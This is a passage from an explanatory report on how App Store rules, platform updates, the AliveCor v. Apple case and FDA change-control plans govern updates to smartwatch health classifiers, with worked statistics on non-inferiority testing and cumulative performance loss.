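An outside developer also needs Apple's permission to distribute its app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require health apps to disclose the data and methods behind their accuracy claims, and Apple rejects apps whose claims it can't validate. The guidelines also say that apps should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions, and that developers should send Apple a link to the documents if a regulator has cleared the app.

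The guidelines also ban apps that claim to measure blood pressure, blood glucose or blood oxygen using only the device's own sensors. This is stricter on blood pressure than FDA's 2026 wellness policy, so a company could meet FDA's conditions and still be unable to offer a blood pressure estimate through an iPhone or Apple Watch app unless it supplied its own sensor.

Apple's reviewers may ask for more than the written rules require. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment*, a developer wrote that Apple had repeatedly rejected an app that estimates diabetes risk and wanted documents from the health regulator of every country where it would be on sale. The app carried disclaimers and used no data from Apple Health or medical devices. This is one developer's account, and Apple's side isn't public.

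Since March 2026, developers have also had to declare whether an app is a regulated medical device. Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status* applies the rule to apps sold in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area if they are in the Medical or Health & Fitness category or often contain medical or treatment information. A developer who answers yes for the United States must provide an FDA registration number, a link to the instructions, the indications for use and safety warnings. Apple shows these on the app's store page.

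The rule applied to new apps immediately. Developers of existing apps have until early 2027, after which they can't submit updates without a declaration, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026). The declaration helps shoppers tell a cleared classifier from a wellness app. But it describes only the app's legal status, so a store page can still list a valid clearance after a watchOS update has made the app less accurate.

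### How an unchanged classifier can fail

A classifier learns from data produced by a particular sensor and set of algorithms, and its maker sets the threshold to suit those data. If the platform later produces different data from the same body, the old threshold may separate sick people from healthy ones less well.

A new optical sensor could raise or lower everyone's HTNF score slightly. At 92.3% specificity, 7.7% of people without hypertension score above the threshold. If monthly average scores followed a bell curve in people with and without hypertension, a rise of a fifth of a standard deviation would increase that share to about 11%, and a fall of the same size would reduce sensitivity from 41% to about 34%. Averaging over 30 days would not remove the error, because it would affect every score. Apple can check for such a shift by having people wear an old and a new watch at the same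 time.

A new sampling schedule can cause a different kind of error. Crosley writes in *Five-Second Heart Rate* that before the Series 12 and Ultra 4 began measuring heart rate every five seconds, Apple's documentation gave the background rate as one attempt every five minutes when the wearer was still. An app that warned of a high heart rate after ten high readings in a row would have taken about 45 minutes to do so on the old schedule. On the new one it would take only 45 seconds, so climbing stairs could trigger the warning. Crosley notes that Apple has announced how often the watch measures heart rate, but not how often it writes the results to HealthKit. He advises developers to count the readings after a full day of wear.

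The definition of a measurement matters too. HealthKit's older measure of heart rate variability is SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals between beats. Crosley found a new one in HealthKit called RMSSD, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each interval and the next. For intervals of 800, 900, 800 and 900 milliseconds, SDNN is 50 and RMSSD is 100. Apple gave RMSSD its own name, so an app that requests SDNN won't receive the new measure.

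Apple can also revise the algorithm behind an existing measurement. For example, five heart rate readings of 72, 95, 68, 101 and 64 beats per minute average 80. A new algorithm that smoothed them to 79, 81, 80, 80 and 80 would give the same average, and a runner might prefer the steadier display. But an AFib classifier that looked for irregular changes in heart rate would no longer find them in the smoothed readings.

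### AliveCor v. Apple

In 2017 AliveCor, a medical technology company, released KardiaBand, a replacement watch band that could record an ECG. Its app included SmartRhythm, which monitored heart rate continuously and prompted the wearer to take an ECG when it found signs of AFib. SmartRhythm used the Workout Mode readings, which came from an Apple algorithm called the Heart Rate Path Optimizer (HRPO).

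Apple introduced a replacement, the Heart Rate Neural Network (HRNN), with watchOS 5 in September 2018. HRPO had relied on the wearer to choose an activity, such as an outdoor run or a pool swim, but HRNN was accurate without that information. Friedland writes that HRNN was consistently more accurate during exercise in Apple's tests. Both algorithms gave a reading about every five seconds.

HRNN was sometimes slower to produce its first reading, so Apple kept HRPO to supply readings for up to the first minute. One workout could contain readings from two algorithms. For a few years HRPO ran in the background for the whole session, although the watch reported at most the first minute of its readings. Apple later improved HRNN and removed HRPO, which changed the data a second time.

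After the 2018 update, AliveCor found that SmartRhythm could no longer recognise AFib accurately. It tried to fix the feature, failed, and discontinued both SmartRhythm and KardiaBand in 2019. The court's opinion does not explain why the new readings were unsuitable, but smoothing of the kind described above is one possible reason. Law Street Media's *Apple’s Counterclaim Axed in App Developer’s Antitrust Suit* quotes an earlier ruling on AliveCor's allegation that Apple sent the update to all earlier models. If that allegation is correct, keeping an old watch would not have avoided the problem.

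AliveCor sued in 2021, arguing that Apple had cut off the old data to "break" rivals of IRNF, which Apple released at about the same time as HRNN. It cited internal documents suggesting that Apple could benefit from being the only owner of both the watch and its heart-monitoring software, and discussions in which Apple recognised that changes to HRPO could harm competitors' features. AliveCor wanted Apple to keep the old algorithm's data available and did not object to HRNN itself, 9to5Mac reported.

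Apple won in both courts, for different reasons. District Judge Jeffrey White entered judgment for the company in February 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Defeats Khosla-Backed AliveCor Suit Over Watch Tech* (2024) reported. He held that replacing HRPO was a product improvement, which is lawful even if a monopolist makes it and it harms competitors.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the result on 8 January 2026 without deciding whether withdrawing the old data was part of the improvement. Friedland treated the withdrawal as a refusal to deal. US antitrust law generally allows a company to choose whom it supplies, partly because forced sharing can discourage investment. AliveCor relied on an exception for an "essential facility", something competitors can't do without. The court rejected this because IRNF uses tachograms, which Apple shares, rather than HRPO data.

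AliveCor replied that tachograms allow competitors to build only "a worse version" of IRNF, and pointed out that nobody had used them to build an alternative. Friedland answered that the exception gives competitors access on equal terms but doesn't entitle them to whatever data would make the best product. The court refused to rehear the case in March 2026, according to MLex's *AliveCor fails to get US appellate rehearing in antitrust case against Apple* (2026).

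This reasoning might not protect Apple in a dispute over hypertension apps. HTNF uses raw PPG, which Apple doesn't share with commercial apps, so Apple couldn't argue that competitors already have the same input. A competitor would still have to prove that PPG from the watch was essential, that it couldn't reasonably obtain an equivalent, and that Apple could feasibly provide access.

### The effect on patients

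The courts decided whether Apple had to share data with a competitor, not whether the update put anyone at risk. Four cardiac specialists argued in a brief supporting AliveCor that the update denied patients access to "potentially life-saving" technology, Law360 reported.

Their concern is strongest for people who already knew they had AFib. A peer-reviewed study had documented SmartRhythm's effectiveness in people with a history of AFib, but IRNF is not for anyone with a diagnosis. Apple's feature for diagnosed users, AFib History, received clearance only in 2022 and doesn't prompt the wearer to take an ECG during an episode.

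On the other hand, HRNN gave more accurate readings to everyone who exercised with the watch, and a rule against changing the algorithm would have kept those users on a worse one. Apple could have avoided the conflict by giving apps both sets of readings, since it was already running HRPO throughout each workout. Supporting both indefinitely would have taken extra work, but Apple could have done so at least for a transition period.

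A broken classifier may be more dangerous before its developer notices the problem than after the feature is removed. A wearer whose app has disappeared knows it isn't monitoring them, but one whose classifier is broken may be reassured by the absence of alerts. The opinion doesn't state how long SmartRhythm ran on the new data before AliveCor noticed, or whether any patient was harmed. It describes KardiaBand as FDA-approved but doesn't state whether FDA had reviewed SmartRhythm, so the case doesn't show whether clearance would have revealed the problem sooner.

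### Who has to notice and retest

Under FDA's guidance, the company responsible for the cleared software has to assess changes to the platform, even if another company made them. If a change could significantly harm the software's safety or effectiveness, the company responsible for the software works out whether it needs a new clearance. It also has to report a death or serious injury that its software may have caused, even if it isn't sure whether the software or the platform was at fault.

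Apple has to assess how watchOS updates affect its own cleared features. But FDA doesn't regulate the watch as a platform, so its guidance doesn't require Apple to test other companies' classifiers or tell those companies that it has retrained a heart rate algorithm.

Developers get some warning of changes because Apple releases test versions of watchOS. *App Store Connect Help* records that in March 2026 developers could start distributing apps built for the watchOS 26.5 beta to testers. A quick trial will show whether an app crashes or stops receiving data, but a loss of accuracy is much harder to detect. A developer would need about 200 people with AFib on the old version and another 200 on the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Recording data from the same people on both versions could reduce the number, but only if the developer could still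 get data from the old version. An outside company may have to wait until a new watch goes on sale before testing its app on the new hardware.

A developer can block its app on watches and watchOS versions it hasn't tested. This prevents bad results, but wearers lose the feature whenever they update, and some may not notice that monitoring has stopped. If the classifier needs retraining, the new version must also pass App Review before wearers can get it.

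Apple can more easily notice a shift, because it knows what it changed and has recordings from both versions. It can't be expected to validate every outside classifier, since it doesn't have the developers' models or clinical data. But it could label each reading with the algorithm version that produced it, publish side-by-side recordings before a release, and keep the old stream available while developers retest. Under the AliveCor decision, a competitor is unlikely to win these measures through an antitrust suit if Apple already shares the data its own feature uses. Before clearing an app, FDA could still ask the developer how it would find out that Apple had changed the input.

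## Getting model updates authorised

Developers will usually want to retrain a classifier that stops working on a new watch, and may want to improve one that already works well. Sending the new model to wearers is easy because watches and phones routinely install software updates, but the model FDA cleared was the old one. Depending on the change, the developer may have to submit a new 510(k) and wait for clearance, record why the change doesn't need one, or follow a plan that FDA authorised in advance.

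### Changes that need a new 510(k)

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) for a device already on sale if its maker changes it in a way that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, or makes a major change to its intended use. The maker can't sell the changed device until FDA clears it.

The maker applies this rule itself, without asking FDA first. FDA acknowledges that it and device makers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. Its guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how FDA interprets these terms for software.

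Under this guidance, a significant improvement needs a submission just as a significant deterioration does. A maker that changes its software to improve clinical results significantly will probably have to file. If the maker's risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, it has to file even if all its routine tests go as expected. If a test gives an unexpected result, the maker has to reconsider a decision not to file. A company therefore can't release a retrained classifier solely because it found the new version to be more accurate.

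A maker can't avoid the rule by splitting a large change into small ones. For each update, it has to compare the new version with the last cleared version, even if it has released others since. Once the combined effect of the changes is significant, it has to file for clearance. If it makes several changes at once, it assesses each one separately and then all of them together.

### FDA's decision steps for software

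FDA arranges the decision as a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software? If so, the maker probably doesn't need a new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that FDA last cleared? If so, the maker probably doesn't need one either.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't already control? If so, the maker should probably file.
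4. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? If so, the maker should probably file.
5. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker should probably file. If not, it documents its reasoning.

"Significant harm" here means an injury that needs professional medical care, a permanent impairment, or death.

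FDA illustrates the questions with invented cases. In one, laboratory software cuts a specimen's barcode short when it reads an invalid character, which could attach results to the wrong patient. The maker doesn't need a new 510(k) to fix the fault, because the cleared specification already described how to handle such characters. In another, a surgical robot stops moving if the readings from two position sensors differ by more than a set amount. The maker widens the tolerance to prevent needless stops and concludes from its analysis that the new limit is safe. It still needs a new 510(k), because it has altered a safeguard against serious injury.

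Whether a change to a classifier's threshold requires a new filing usually depends on the last question. Suppose Apple wanted HTNF to catch more cases and lowered the threshold by a fifth of a standard deviation. Under the bell-curve assumption in the earlier sensor example, sensitivity would rise from 41% to about 49%, and the false alarm rate from 7.7% to about 11%. Apple would probably have to file because the threshold directly determines how well the feature performs, even though Apple might argue that neither change creates a new risk of serious harm.

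FDA also warns about changes that aren't meant to affect performance. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm could affect performance indirectly, so it may need a new 510(k) even if the maker's performance claims stay the same. The same caution applies to software changes that support a new operating system or new hardware. A developer that adapts its app to a new version of watchOS therefore has to work through the questions even if it doesn't change the model.

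### The record of a decision not to file

If the maker concludes that it doesn't need a new 510(k), it keeps a written analysis on file. FDA's quality rules require makers to review, approve and record every design change, whether or not it needs a submission. Since February 2026 these rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, under which the record belongs in the product's "medical device file".

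FDA doesn't receive the record when the maker writes it, but an investigator can ask for it during an inspection. If the maker later submits a 510(k) for a larger change, it should also describe earlier changes to anything its previous submission covered. FDA may therefore learn of a small change years after wearers received it, or not at all.

This arrangement saves FDA from reviewing thousands of bug fixes, most of which don't affect patients. Its weakness is that the company releasing an update also judges whether it is significant. The public can't check that judgement, because makers don't have to publish their records. If a watch classifier gets a new version and FDA's database shows no new clearance, an outsider can't tell whether the maker left the model unchanged, made a change it considered minor, or used a plan that FDA had authorised.

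### Two updates that makers submitted

When Apple replaced IRNF's original rhythm classifier with a convolutional neural network in 2021, it submitted a new 510(k) with the 2018 version as the predicate. The intended use, the indications and what the wearer saw stayed the same, so Apple could reuse its usability report from the first version. The list of compatible watches changed from "Series 1 and later" to the Series 3, 4, 5 and SE. FDA cleared the new version 73 days after receiving the submission.

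According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, Apple tested the new and old versions on the same sensor data and showed that the new version's sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. Because both versions analysed the same recordings, any difference in their results comes from the software, not the participants. But the summary includes sensitivity and specificity figures only for the new version, so readers can't tell whether the network detected more AFib than the old algorithm or about the same amount.

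Samsung changed much more in version 2.0 of its Sleep Apnea Feature, which looks for signs that the wearer's breathing is repeatedly disrupted during sleep. FDA cleared it on 20 July 2026. The summary that FDA (2026) published compares it with the original:

| | Original feature | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Blood oxygen and sleep data | The same, plus PPG and accelerometer data |
| Wearable | Galaxy Watch | Galaxy Watch or Galaxy Ring |
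| Minimum age | 22 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 82.7% | 90.8% on the watch, 77.9% on the ring |
| Specificity | 87.7% | 90.3% on the watch, 95.9% on the ring |

Samsung also revised the deep learning algorithm, training it on about 2,400 overnight recordings from more than 1,100 people. It then ran a new clinical study in which participants wore a watch and a ring during two nights of polysomnography, the standard laboratory sleep test. The main analysis covered 475 people for the watch and 469 for the ring.

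The watch results look better than the original's, but they come from a different study, so part of the gain may be due to different participants. Apple's comparison on the same data avoids this problem.

The ring is harder to assess. Its sensitivity was lower than that of its predicate, the original watch feature. Samsung's summary instead describes the ring as substantially equivalent to Apple's Sleep Apnea Notification Feature, a "reference device" with a sensitivity of 66.3% and a specificity of 98.5%. The ring detected 85.5% of cases in men but only 63.2% in women. Samsung describes performance as "reasonably consistent" across groups, which understates this gap of 22 percentage points.

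FDA's database shows that the agency received Samsung's submission on 26 March, so the review took 116 days. The clearance letter gives a later date of receipt, 17 June, which probably refers to a revised version. Samsung also had to run a clinical study before submitting. If every retrained model needed a similar study and review, a company might keep an outdated classifier on the market because a modest improvement didn't justify the work.

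### Authorising changes in advance

FDA proposed a way around this in a 2019 discussion paper. A maker would describe future changes to its AI software and how it would test them, and FDA would review that description together with the product. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law calls the description a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and covers devices generally, not only those that use AI.

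A change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new 510(k). According to the text in the U.S. Code, FDA may clear a plan for a 510(k) device on two conditions:

- The device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes.
- The device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

The first condition prevents a maker from winning clearance for a weak classifier by promising to improve it later. The second limits how much the maker can change the classifier.

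The law also requires a company that compares its new device with a predicate to use the version that FDA cleared, not one the maker has since changed under its plan. A changed version can become a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This restriction partly addresses the concern that a chain of predicates can drift away from anything FDA has examined.

FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued a new version in August 2025, on the 18th according to the National Law Review. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, noted that the December text covered much the same types of modification as the 2023 draft, although FDA had broadened the title from machine learning to AI. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods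 for making them and their likely impact. The December text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), names and defines these three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, with specifications for the changed device.
- The **modification protocol** sets out step by step how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the pass marks.
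- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a maker plans to retrain a hypertension classifier once it has recordings from more people. The description would state which parts of the model the maker may retrain. The protocol would state where the new data come from, how the maker keeps test data apart from training data, how many people it will test the new version on, and how much worse that version may perform than the cleared one. The impact assessment might note that retraining could improve the classifier for most wearers but make it worse for a small group, and would identify the test that checks for this.

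### Which changes qualify

A plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. A security patch doesn't belong in one, because the maker can already release it and keep a record. FDA also has to decide on each change in the plan, so a general promise to "improve the model" isn't enough.

The published plans for watch features give an idea of what FDA accepts. Apple's plan for IRNF and Samsung's plan for version 2.0 both rule out changes to the intended use, and both require the maker to verify and validate each change using the methods in the plan. Samsung's plan covers retraining the neural network, changing how the software prepares its input, and changing the rules that turn several nights of data into a result. It would not have covered the changes Samsung made to create version 2.0, because it doesn't cover lowering the age limit and it forbids changing the hardware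 sensors or the software that runs them at the same time as the algorithm.

The FDA encourages makers to discuss a proposed plan with the agency before submitting it, but can authorise the plan only together with a device. A maker that wants to add to an authorised plan generally has to file again.

Makers have to follow their plans exactly. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a maker needs a new submission for a change that isn't in the plan, or that can't follow the plan's methods or meet its acceptance criteria. Under the December 2024 guidance, departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell. FDA can then seize the products or seek a court order. But a maker doesn't have to use its plan, and may submit a 510(k) for a change that the plan covers.

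Under a plan, the FDA reviews the test protocol before the maker tests the new model. The maker then runs the test, decides whether the model has passed and, if so, releases it. In an ordinary 510(k), the FDA sees the new model's results and can ask why the classifier did worse in one group of people. A plan works well if the protocol covers what might go wrong, but a model can pass and reach wearers with a problem the protocol doesn't cover.

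### What users must be told

Section 515C lets FDA decide whether a plan must include labelling for safe use as the device changes, a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as the plan intended, or performance requirements for the changes.

FDA recommends that the maker state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so users know an update may change its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the maker should describe what it changed, how the device now performs, which data it used and how it tested the new version. It should also explain how users will learn of changes, such as through a version history. These are recommendations, but the maker should also update the labelling as its authorised plan specifies.

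Apple's plans for IRNF and HTNF both include a procedure for updating the instructions for use with a summary of the changes, a description of the algorithm's performance, and details of availability and compatibility. For IRNF, Apple commits to publishing the instructions on its website and making them accessible in the Health app. Samsung's plan includes an update notice as well as revised labelling.

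A notice is more likely to reach wearers than a revised document they have to look for. Most probably don't reread the instructions for a feature that runs in the background. Someone who has had no alerts for a year may not know that the model changed twice during it, and they would need to know this to judge what the lack of alerts means.

### Apple's two plans compared

Apple submitted its plan for IRNF on 25 April 2023, three weeks after FDA issued its draft guidance. The plan was the only change in the submission, which FDA cleared after 87 days. For HTNF, Apple included a plan in the feature's first 510(k).

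The table compares the public summaries of the two plans, which Innolitics reproduces for IRNF and FDA published for HTNF.

| | IRNF plan (July 2023) | HTNF plan (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes, on additional data, with the same architecture and number of parameters | Yes, with no published limits |
| Model settings | Threshold for calling a tachogram irregular | "Basic hyper-parameters", and how the network processes PPG channels |
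| Input | No change of signal type | New PPG input characteristics, and demographic data |
| Quantisation | Not listed | Yes |
| Notification rule | Number of irregular tachograms, and the period in which they must occur | Logic for sending a notification, and less data before sending one |
| Combined changes | Classifier or confirmation cycle, not both | No published restriction |
| Comparison | With the IRNF 2.0 release | With the initial HTNF release |
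| Test of the change | Equivalent sensitivity and specificity for the classifier; equivalent PPV for the confirmation cycle | Non-inferior performance, using one watch or two |
| Learning during use | No | No |

As with IRNF, Apple has to lock each modified HTNF algorithm before releasing it.

Under the IRNF plan, Apple can retrain the classifier only if it keeps the network's structure and size, so the plan would not have covered the 2021 switch to a convolutional network. The plan also doesn't allow Apple to change the classifier and the confirmation cycle together. Testing them separately makes it easier to find the cause if performance falls.

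The published test for the confirmation cycle has a gap because it covers only PPV. Apple could raise PPV by requiring more irregular tachograms before a notification, but the feature would then miss more AFib. In the earlier example, where the classifier labels 95% of tachograms correctly during AFib, requiring all six tachograms to be irregular instead of five would cut the share of episodes detected from about 97% to about 74%. The stricter rule would still easily pass a test of PPV. Apple's full protocol may also check sensitivity, but the public summary doesn't mention such a check.

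The HTNF plan gives Apple more freedom. The summary doesn't define "PPG input characteristics", but the term could include the length or sampling rate of each segment. Hyper-parameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how quickly a model adjusts its weights. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and power. The rounding changes each score slightly, so a wearer whose monthly average was just below the threshold could move just above it.

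At present, two people with identical pulse recordings get identical scores. If the classifier also took demographic inputs such as age, it could give the older person a higher score simply because hypertension is more common at that age. This might improve accuracy overall, but it could also make the feature even less likely to detect hypertension in younger people, for whom it already works less well.

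The plan also allows Apple to send notifications based on less data. More wearers would then get a result, including people who wear the watch only occasionally. But an average of fewer scores is less reliable. If the errors in individual scores are independent, halving the number of scores increases the random error in the average by about 41%.

The plan also seems to cover new hardware, because Apple uses the two-watch test to compare the updated feature on an "updated platform" with the initial release. Participants wear one watch on each wrist for 30 days and swap them on day 15, with the starting wrist chosen at random. Because the same person wears both watches at once, a difference between the results is unlikely to come from a change in their blood pressure, and the swap reduces the effect of any difference between their wrists.

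### Sorting five possible updates to HTNF

The table applies the rules to five hypothetical updates.

| Update | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network on more recordings, and pass the plan's test | Within the plan | The plan lists retraining |
| Add the wearer's age as an input, and pass the test | Within the plan | The plan lists demographic inputs |
| Release a retrained model that fails the test | New 510(k) | The plan lists the change, but the model doesn't meet the criteria |
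| Offer the feature to people aged 18 to 21 | New 510(k) | The plan doesn't list it, and Apple would need evidence for a new group of users |
| Correct a fault that shows the wrong date in the notification history | Neither | The correction restores the cleared specification, so Apple documents it |

A model that many doctors might prefer can still fail the test. Lowering the threshold as described earlier would detect hypertension in about 8 more of every 100 people who have it, but would also cause false alarms in about 3 more of every 100 people who don't. If the plan requires non-inferiority for both sensitivity and specificity, and allows specificity to fall by only two percentage points, the new version would fail. Apple would then have to submit a new 510(k) asking FDA to weigh the extra detections against the extra false alarms. Plans are therefore better suited to changes that make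 no measure noticeably worse than to changes that improve one measure but worsen another.

It's less clear whether the plan covers support for a watch with a new optical sensor. The two-watch test appears to be designed for this case, but the published list of changes doesn't mention new hardware. If the full plan covers new sensors, Apple could release HTNF on the new watch after testing it there, without waiting for FDA. If the plan covers only changes to the software's input, a new sensor could still need a 510(k).

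Christoffel reported in August 2026 that FDA was reviewing an upgrade to HTNF. If the report is correct, Apple submitted the upgrade for review even though HTNF already had a plan. The upgrade may go beyond what the plan covers, or Apple may have chosen to file when it didn't have to. A new clearance would also allow Apple to replace the plan with a broader one.

### How many AI devices have a plan

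FDA's 510(k) database now records whether the agency authorised a plan with the device. It lists one for Samsung's sleep apnea update and one for Samsung's Hearing Aid Feature, which FDA cleared on 31 July 2026. That makes four consumer health features with authorised plans, counting Apple's IRNF and HTNF.

These four do not show what share of all AI devices have a plan. Apple and Samsung have large regulatory teams and can recruit hundreds of people for a study. A small developer may not know which changes it will want in two years, or be able to promise a clinical test for each. FDA said in December 2024 that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed were for machine learning devices, but gave no number.

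A count of authorised plans would also show little about how much makers use them, because each database entry records that a plan exists but not how many updates, if any, the maker has released under it.

### What the public summary leaves out

FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance a change must achieve, and how users will learn about it. Makers can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Apple's summary for HTNF covers most of these points but gives no figures for the required performance. It states that the plan contains acceptance criteria and a method for choosing the sample size, but includes neither.

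The most important missing number is the non-inferiority margin, which limits how much worse an update can be than the original. The summary would use the term "non-inferiority" whether the margin allowed a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity or ten.

The published list also omits the limits on each change, giving only short labels such as "Retraining". According to the summary, the plan defines "specific regions of potential modifications". FDA has presumably seen the details, but an outside researcher can't tell whether Apple may retrain only the linear model that produces the risk score or also the much larger network beneath it.

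The summary mentions demographic requirements for the test, but not whether an update has to pass in each group separately. Overall sensitivity can stay the same even if it falls in one group. For example, suppose sensitivity is 55% for people aged 60 and over and 38% for younger people, as in the earlier illustration, and about 19% of people with hypertension are in the older group. If an update raised the older group's sensitivity to 70% and lowered the younger group's to 34.5%, overall sensitivity would stay at about 41.2%. The update would pass an overall sensitivity test despite being worse for most people with hypertension. The IRNF summary is slightly more detailed, stating that each test set must meet minimum requirements for age, sex, race and skin tone based on the US population, but it doesn't mention separate pass marks either.

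Apple has good reasons to keep some of this private. A full protocol could reveal how Apple collects data and which features it is working on. But the margin is a percentage, and competitors would learn almost nothing from it about how the model works. Japan's regulator has already published HTNF's performance goals. If FDA required makers to publish the margin and any separate pass marks for different groups, doctors and wearers would know how much worse an authorised update could be.

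## Testing a long series of updates

Apple's plan for HTNF lets the company release a changed version if it passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new version isn't worse than a reference by more than a stated margin. Even if each test works as intended, the feature can still get worse over many updates. How much worse depends mainly on which version serves as the reference and how many candidate models the company tries.

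### The non-inferiority test

Suppose a study measures sensitivity. Let *d* be the new version's sensitivity minus the reference's, and let *M* be the margin. The new version passes if:

*d* − 1.96 × SE > −*M*

SE is the standard error, which measures how much *d* would vary by chance from one study to another. The factor of 1.96 gives the test a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, so a version whose true loss is exactly *M* has a 2.5% chance of passing, and a worse version has a smaller chance.

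Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the new version does 1 point worse in the study. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the left side is about −2.6 and the version passes. With a standard error of 1.5 points, it is about −3.9 and the version fails. A small, imprecise study therefore makes the test harder to pass.

A company could instead release every update unless its study found significant harm, but a small study rarely finds significant harm, so this rule can let harmful updates through. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this rule with a non-inferiority test for a model that is truly 20 points worse than the old one, using a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The "no detected harm" rule releases the model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1%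 of the time.

### One watch or two

FDA's published plan summary describes two ways to collect the data. In tests of a changed model, each participant wears one watch on their preferred wrist. In tests of a changed platform, such as a new watch, each participant wears an old and a new watch at the same time and swaps them between wrists on day 15.

With one watch, Apple can run both versions of the model on the same recordings, as it did for IRNF in 2021, although the summary doesn't state that it will. This doesn't work for a new sensor, because the old watch can't record what the new sensor would have measured.

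Even with the swap, some differences remain because the two watches may record the pulse at different times. A person whose average score is near the threshold could get a notification from only one watch, even if both had the same sensor and software.

The two-watch test also measures the model and the hardware together. If Apple changed both, a better model could make up for a sensor less suited to the feature.

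### Why pairing saves participants

Hypertension is easier to detect in some people than in others. If Apple tested two versions on separate groups, one group might contain more of the easy cases by chance. A paired design avoids this by testing both versions on the same people.

In a paired design, a person whom both versions flag, or both miss, adds nothing to the measured difference, so only the people on whom the versions disagree affect the result. Balachandran (2026) bases a testing method on this fact in *Pay Only for Disagreement*.

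The number of people with hypertension that a study needs is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* ÷ *M*²

The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so a new version that is exactly as good as the reference passes 80% of the time. *V* is the variance each person contributes. When a separate group tests each version, *V* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the sensitivity, and each group needs *n* people. In a paired design, the same *n* people test both versions, and *V* is the share of people with hypertension on whom the versions disagree.

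Apple hasn't published its margin, so the 3 points are an assumption. At 41% sensitivity, *V* for separate groups is 2 × 0.41 × 0.59, or 0.484. A study with separate groups would need about 4,200 people with hypertension per version, or 8,400 in total. If the versions disagree on 10% of people with hypertension, a paired study would need about 870.

The margin has a large effect on the size of the study:

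| Margin | Separate groups, people with hypertension per version | Paired design, people with hypertension in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,500 | 1,960 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 870 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 310 |
| 10 points | 380 | 80 |

Even the paired study would be larger than the one Apple ran to validate HTNF. Apple enrolled 2,229 people in that study, and 585 of those it analysed had hypertension. With the same mix of participants and the same dropout rate, Apple would have to enrol about 3,300 people to get 870 with hypertension, and each would have to take cuff readings for a month. If only 585 participants had hypertension again, an equally good update would pass the test with a 3-point margin about 63% of the time.

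The 10% disagreement rate is also an assumption. Two watches would probably disagree more often than two models running on the same recordings, and at a rate of 15% the study would need about 1,300 people with hypertension. The update may also have to pass a specificity test. If the sensitivity and specificity tests each have 80% power, an equally good version passes both only 64% of the time, because the tests use different people and their errors are independent.

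### Small losses that add up

A margin permits a small loss in performance, and a company that releases many updates may take that loss repeatedly. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which they call "bio-creep", in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

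Suppose Apple compared each version of HTNF only with the one before it, and each of five updates lost 2 points of sensitivity:

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since initial release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial release | 41% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 39% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Update 2 | 37% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Update 3 | 35% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Update 4 | 33% | 2 points | 8 points |
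| Update 5 | 31% | 2 points | 10 points |

Each update's loss of sensitivity is within the 3-point margin, but the last version misses about a quarter of the cases that the first would have found. Its sensitivity is barely above the original study's 30% goal.

This is unlikely to happen, because a version that is 2 points worse usually fails the test. In the paired study of 870 people, the standard error is about 1.07 points, so a version passes only if its measured loss is below about 0.9 points. A version with a true loss of 2 points passes about 15% of the time. The chance that five such updates in a row would all pass on their first attempt is less than one in 10,000.

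A worse model is much more likely to pass if the company can keep trying. If ten candidates are each 2 points worse than the current version and their test errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one passes. On average, it would take about 33 such candidates to get five through. The risk of bio-creep is therefore small for a company that tests one carefully chosen update a year, but serious for one that generates dozens of models and releases whatever passes.

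Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose updates alternately weakened sensitivity and specificity. Each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the margin was 5 points. Candidates also had to be significantly better on at least one measure, a requirement that isn't in the public summary of HTNF's plan. Comparing each candidate with the last approved version led to about nine approvals on average, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Comparing each candidate with the initial version kept both measures at about 78%.

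The researchers designed those candidates to cause bio-creep. In another simulation, candidates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. Comparing with the last version worked well in that simulation, and the final model reached about 80% on both measures.

### Comparing every update with the initial release

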